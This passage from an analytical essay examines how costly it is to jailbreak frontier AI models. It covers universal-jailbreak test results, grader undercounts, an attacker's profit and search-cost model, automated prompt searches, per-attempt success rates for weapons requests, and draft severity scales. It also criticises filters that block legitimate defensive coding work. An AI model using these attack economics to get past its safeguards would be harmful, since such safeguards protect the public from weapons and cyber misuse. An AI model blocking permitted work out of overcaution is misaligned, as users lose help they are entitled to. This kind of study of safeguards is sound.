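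The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Three automated graders judged every answer. Compared with 600 human judgements, they missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly accepted only 2.3% of failures. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. Strong attacks probably produce answers that are easier to grade, so the actual undercount should be smaller.

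Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's replies because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. One excluded attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, had already beaten Anthropic's filters. A zero in the table, like any score on fixed attacks, is therefore only a lower bound on a model's weakness.

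The test also covered each company's safeguards as a whole, so the results don't show whether a request failed because a filter blocked it or because the model itself had learned to refuse. Filters plausibly explain much of the gap, and Timm and colleagues recommend that the developers who did badly screen requests, reasoning and answers separately. Confirming the filters' role would require running the same attacks on the same model with the filter switched off, which only the developer can do.

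A company's newer model is not necessarily harder to evade than its predecessor. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that the expert had found in Grok 4.3. But in each of the other four domains it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall in Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the flagship models at the end of June, yielded no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors, so this test can't show whether the successors are harder to evade.

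### An attacker who can choose his model

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. For each model he can compare

profit = n · (G − W) − S

and choose the one with the highest result. Suppose a criminal expects to make $5,000 with help from Grok and $8,000 with help from the more capable Fable, and nothing but the search costs him anything. With search costs of $58 and $14,000, Grok brings him a profit of $4,942 and Fable a loss of $6,000. He uses Grok, and a still better filter on Fable would change nothing. If Grok's developer raised the price to $14,000 as well, he would give up.

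A strong filter mainly protects abilities that no weakly guarded model can match. If Fable's help were worth $30,000 to an attacker and Grok's $5,000, he would pay for the harder search for a way past Fable's filter. A company far ahead of its rivals therefore gets more protection from a good filter than a company whose rivals offer nearly the same abilities with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's rules include this comparison. The company tries to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and regards the rest as low-risk. There is a good case for this approach to vulnerabilities, because software companies can fix the flaws they know about and attackers can already find the same flaws with other models. It would be risky as a general rule, because if every developer allowed whatever some other model already provides, the developer with the loosest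 filter would set the limits for all of them.

### Expert hours

In 2025 Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude and Gemini.

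The newer figure of six hours, compared with seven earlier, doesn't support the expectation that the 2025 rise would continue at the same speed. But it doesn't mean that progress has stopped, because the models and harmful tasks were different and the testers have had more practice.

Hours are also becoming a poorer measure of cost. When another chatbot refused to help the same team with a biological weapon, the experts let an algorithm send it thousands of prompts until it gave in. The full search cost has at least three parts:

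S = (hourly wage × hours) + (price per query × queries) + (price per account × accounts lost)

Evasion can become more expensive even as it takes less expert time. At invented prices, seven hours of manual work at $100 an hour costs $700. With automation, an attacker might need one hour, 20,000 queries at one cent each and ten accounts at $5 each, which comes to $350. If the developer then introduces identity checks that raise the price of an account to $500, the total rises to $5,300, more than seven times the cost of the manual attack, for one-seventh of the expert time. Rising hours can also be misleading if somebody turns the result of that work into a program and shares it, because others then don't have to repeat the work.

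FAR.AI's dollar figures have the opposite gap, because they cover the cost of finding an attack with an existing toolkit but not the work of building that toolkit. FAR.AI warns that the figures aren't market prices.

### Results from late 2026

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions and draws its test attacks from them. The tracker gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds, for 54 models. The chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Gray Swan reported on in November 2026. It was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

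These are low rates for one attempt, but attackers can make many. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on chemical weapons after 12 attempts against Gemini 4 Neon and after about 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since one that fails for a good reason will probably fail again with small changes. Still, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

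FAR.AI's zeros and Gray Swan's 1.4% would be compatible even if the two had tested the same models. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks. An expert who needs a single answer can succeed with an attack that nearly always fails, provided he can keep trying. How much this costs him depends mostly on how quickly the developer notices and bans him, which neither test measured.

Gray Swan (2026) pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also tests models privately for AI companies. It has published a conflict-of-interest policy and lets others use its data. Because its test questions are private, developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check how hard they are. The tracker could become the best evidence of a trend if Gray Swan runs the same attacks on new models for several years. Even then, a falling success rate might only mean that developers had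 learned to stop those particular attacks.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable was partly about how serious the Amazon report was, and no agreed scale existed. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of one for cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, followed in November with a draft that Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls strikingly similar. Both score the same four things, which correspond closely to the terms of the attacker's calculation:

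| What the scales score | Anthropic's name | The Forum's name | Term in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | G, the gain per use |
| How many kinds of task it works on | Breadth | Capability scope | n, the number of uses |
| How little effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | W, the cost per use |
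| How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | S, the search cost |

The first two rows measure the benefit to the attacker. The last two measure the attacker's costs, with lower costs scoring higher, so a well-known trick that works the first time scores high on both of the last two rows.

Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the level is 0. Staff can raise the level afterwards, for example if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

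The Forum grades each item from 0 to 3. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one with no safeguards. A 3 for scope means the same technique works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack. For deployment, 0 means a skilled person has to steer the model throughout, and 3 means a novice can use the technique with little effort. For discovery, 0 means finding the technique takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure, and 3 means anyone can look it up. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important item and uses it to set both an upper and a lower limit on the final rating. It was accepting comments on the draft until 21 December and advised people not to rely on it in the meantime.

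Adding up the scores can rank a jailbreak above one that some attackers would much prefer. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for gain, 1 for breadth and 0 for both kinds of ease, for a total of 5. Another scores 1 for gain, 1 for breadth and 2 for each kind of ease, for a total of 6. The second ranks higher, but a state that can fund any search would much prefer the first. Anthropic's option to raise a level could correct this, as could the Forum's rule about capability gain. A simpler remedy would be to publish all four scores, since a developer worried about fraudsters and one worried about states care about different scores.

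If Anthropic is right about what weaker models could do, the Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain and so get level 0, however easy it was to use. Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute in which low capability gain was its main defence, so it had an interest in letting a zero on that item decide the level. The rule is still sensible, because an attacker who gains nothing from a technique has no motive to use it. But the gain is hard to measure, because someone has to establish what every other available model and tool can do. In June, the company under scrutiny ran those tests itself.

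Neither scale can show whether filters are improving, because both measure gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer could therefore report fewer serious jailbreaks each year just because its competitors' models had improved.

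The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok models did worst in FAR.AI's comparison, isn't one of them. A common scale could help the members agree on which jailbreaks to fix first, but it puts little pressure on SpaceXAI.

### A higher price and who pays it

The evidence that evasion is getting harder is strongest for attackers who rely on public techniques and want reliable help from the best-guarded models. In July 2026, none of 1,500 combinations of these techniques worked universally against Claude or GPT. Skilled teams still need only hours, according to the most recent figure, and automation may reduce that time further. For an attacker willing to accept help from any capable model, the cost was $58.

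Part of the improvement required more money and staff. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. The rest burdens ordinary users, through the wider margin and the new classifier's extra false positives. Interrupting programmers may be justified if the stricter filter stops attacks that would otherwise do serious damage, but it achieves almost nothing if the filter mostly stops people from getting code that Haiku would write for them.

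The suspension harmed honest users far more than the filter could have in the same time. Every request to Fable failed for 19 days, and customers had to use weaker models, as they do when the filter blocks a request. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests would take 1,900 days, more than five years, to block as many.

The threat of another suspension also gives the developer a reason to block more. A false negative used to expose Anthropic to the harm that the answer might do and some damage to its reputation. Since June, it may also lose the company weeks of sales, even if the answer was harmless. In Dalvi and colleagues' formula, a higher cost for false negatives lowers the best threshold for blocking. The new classifier fits this pattern, because it blocks a behaviour that Anthropic describes as routine defensive work. A government that reacts strongly to minor jailbreaks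 can therefore make evasion more expensive, but the stricter filter also blocks some people who are fixing bugs in their own code.
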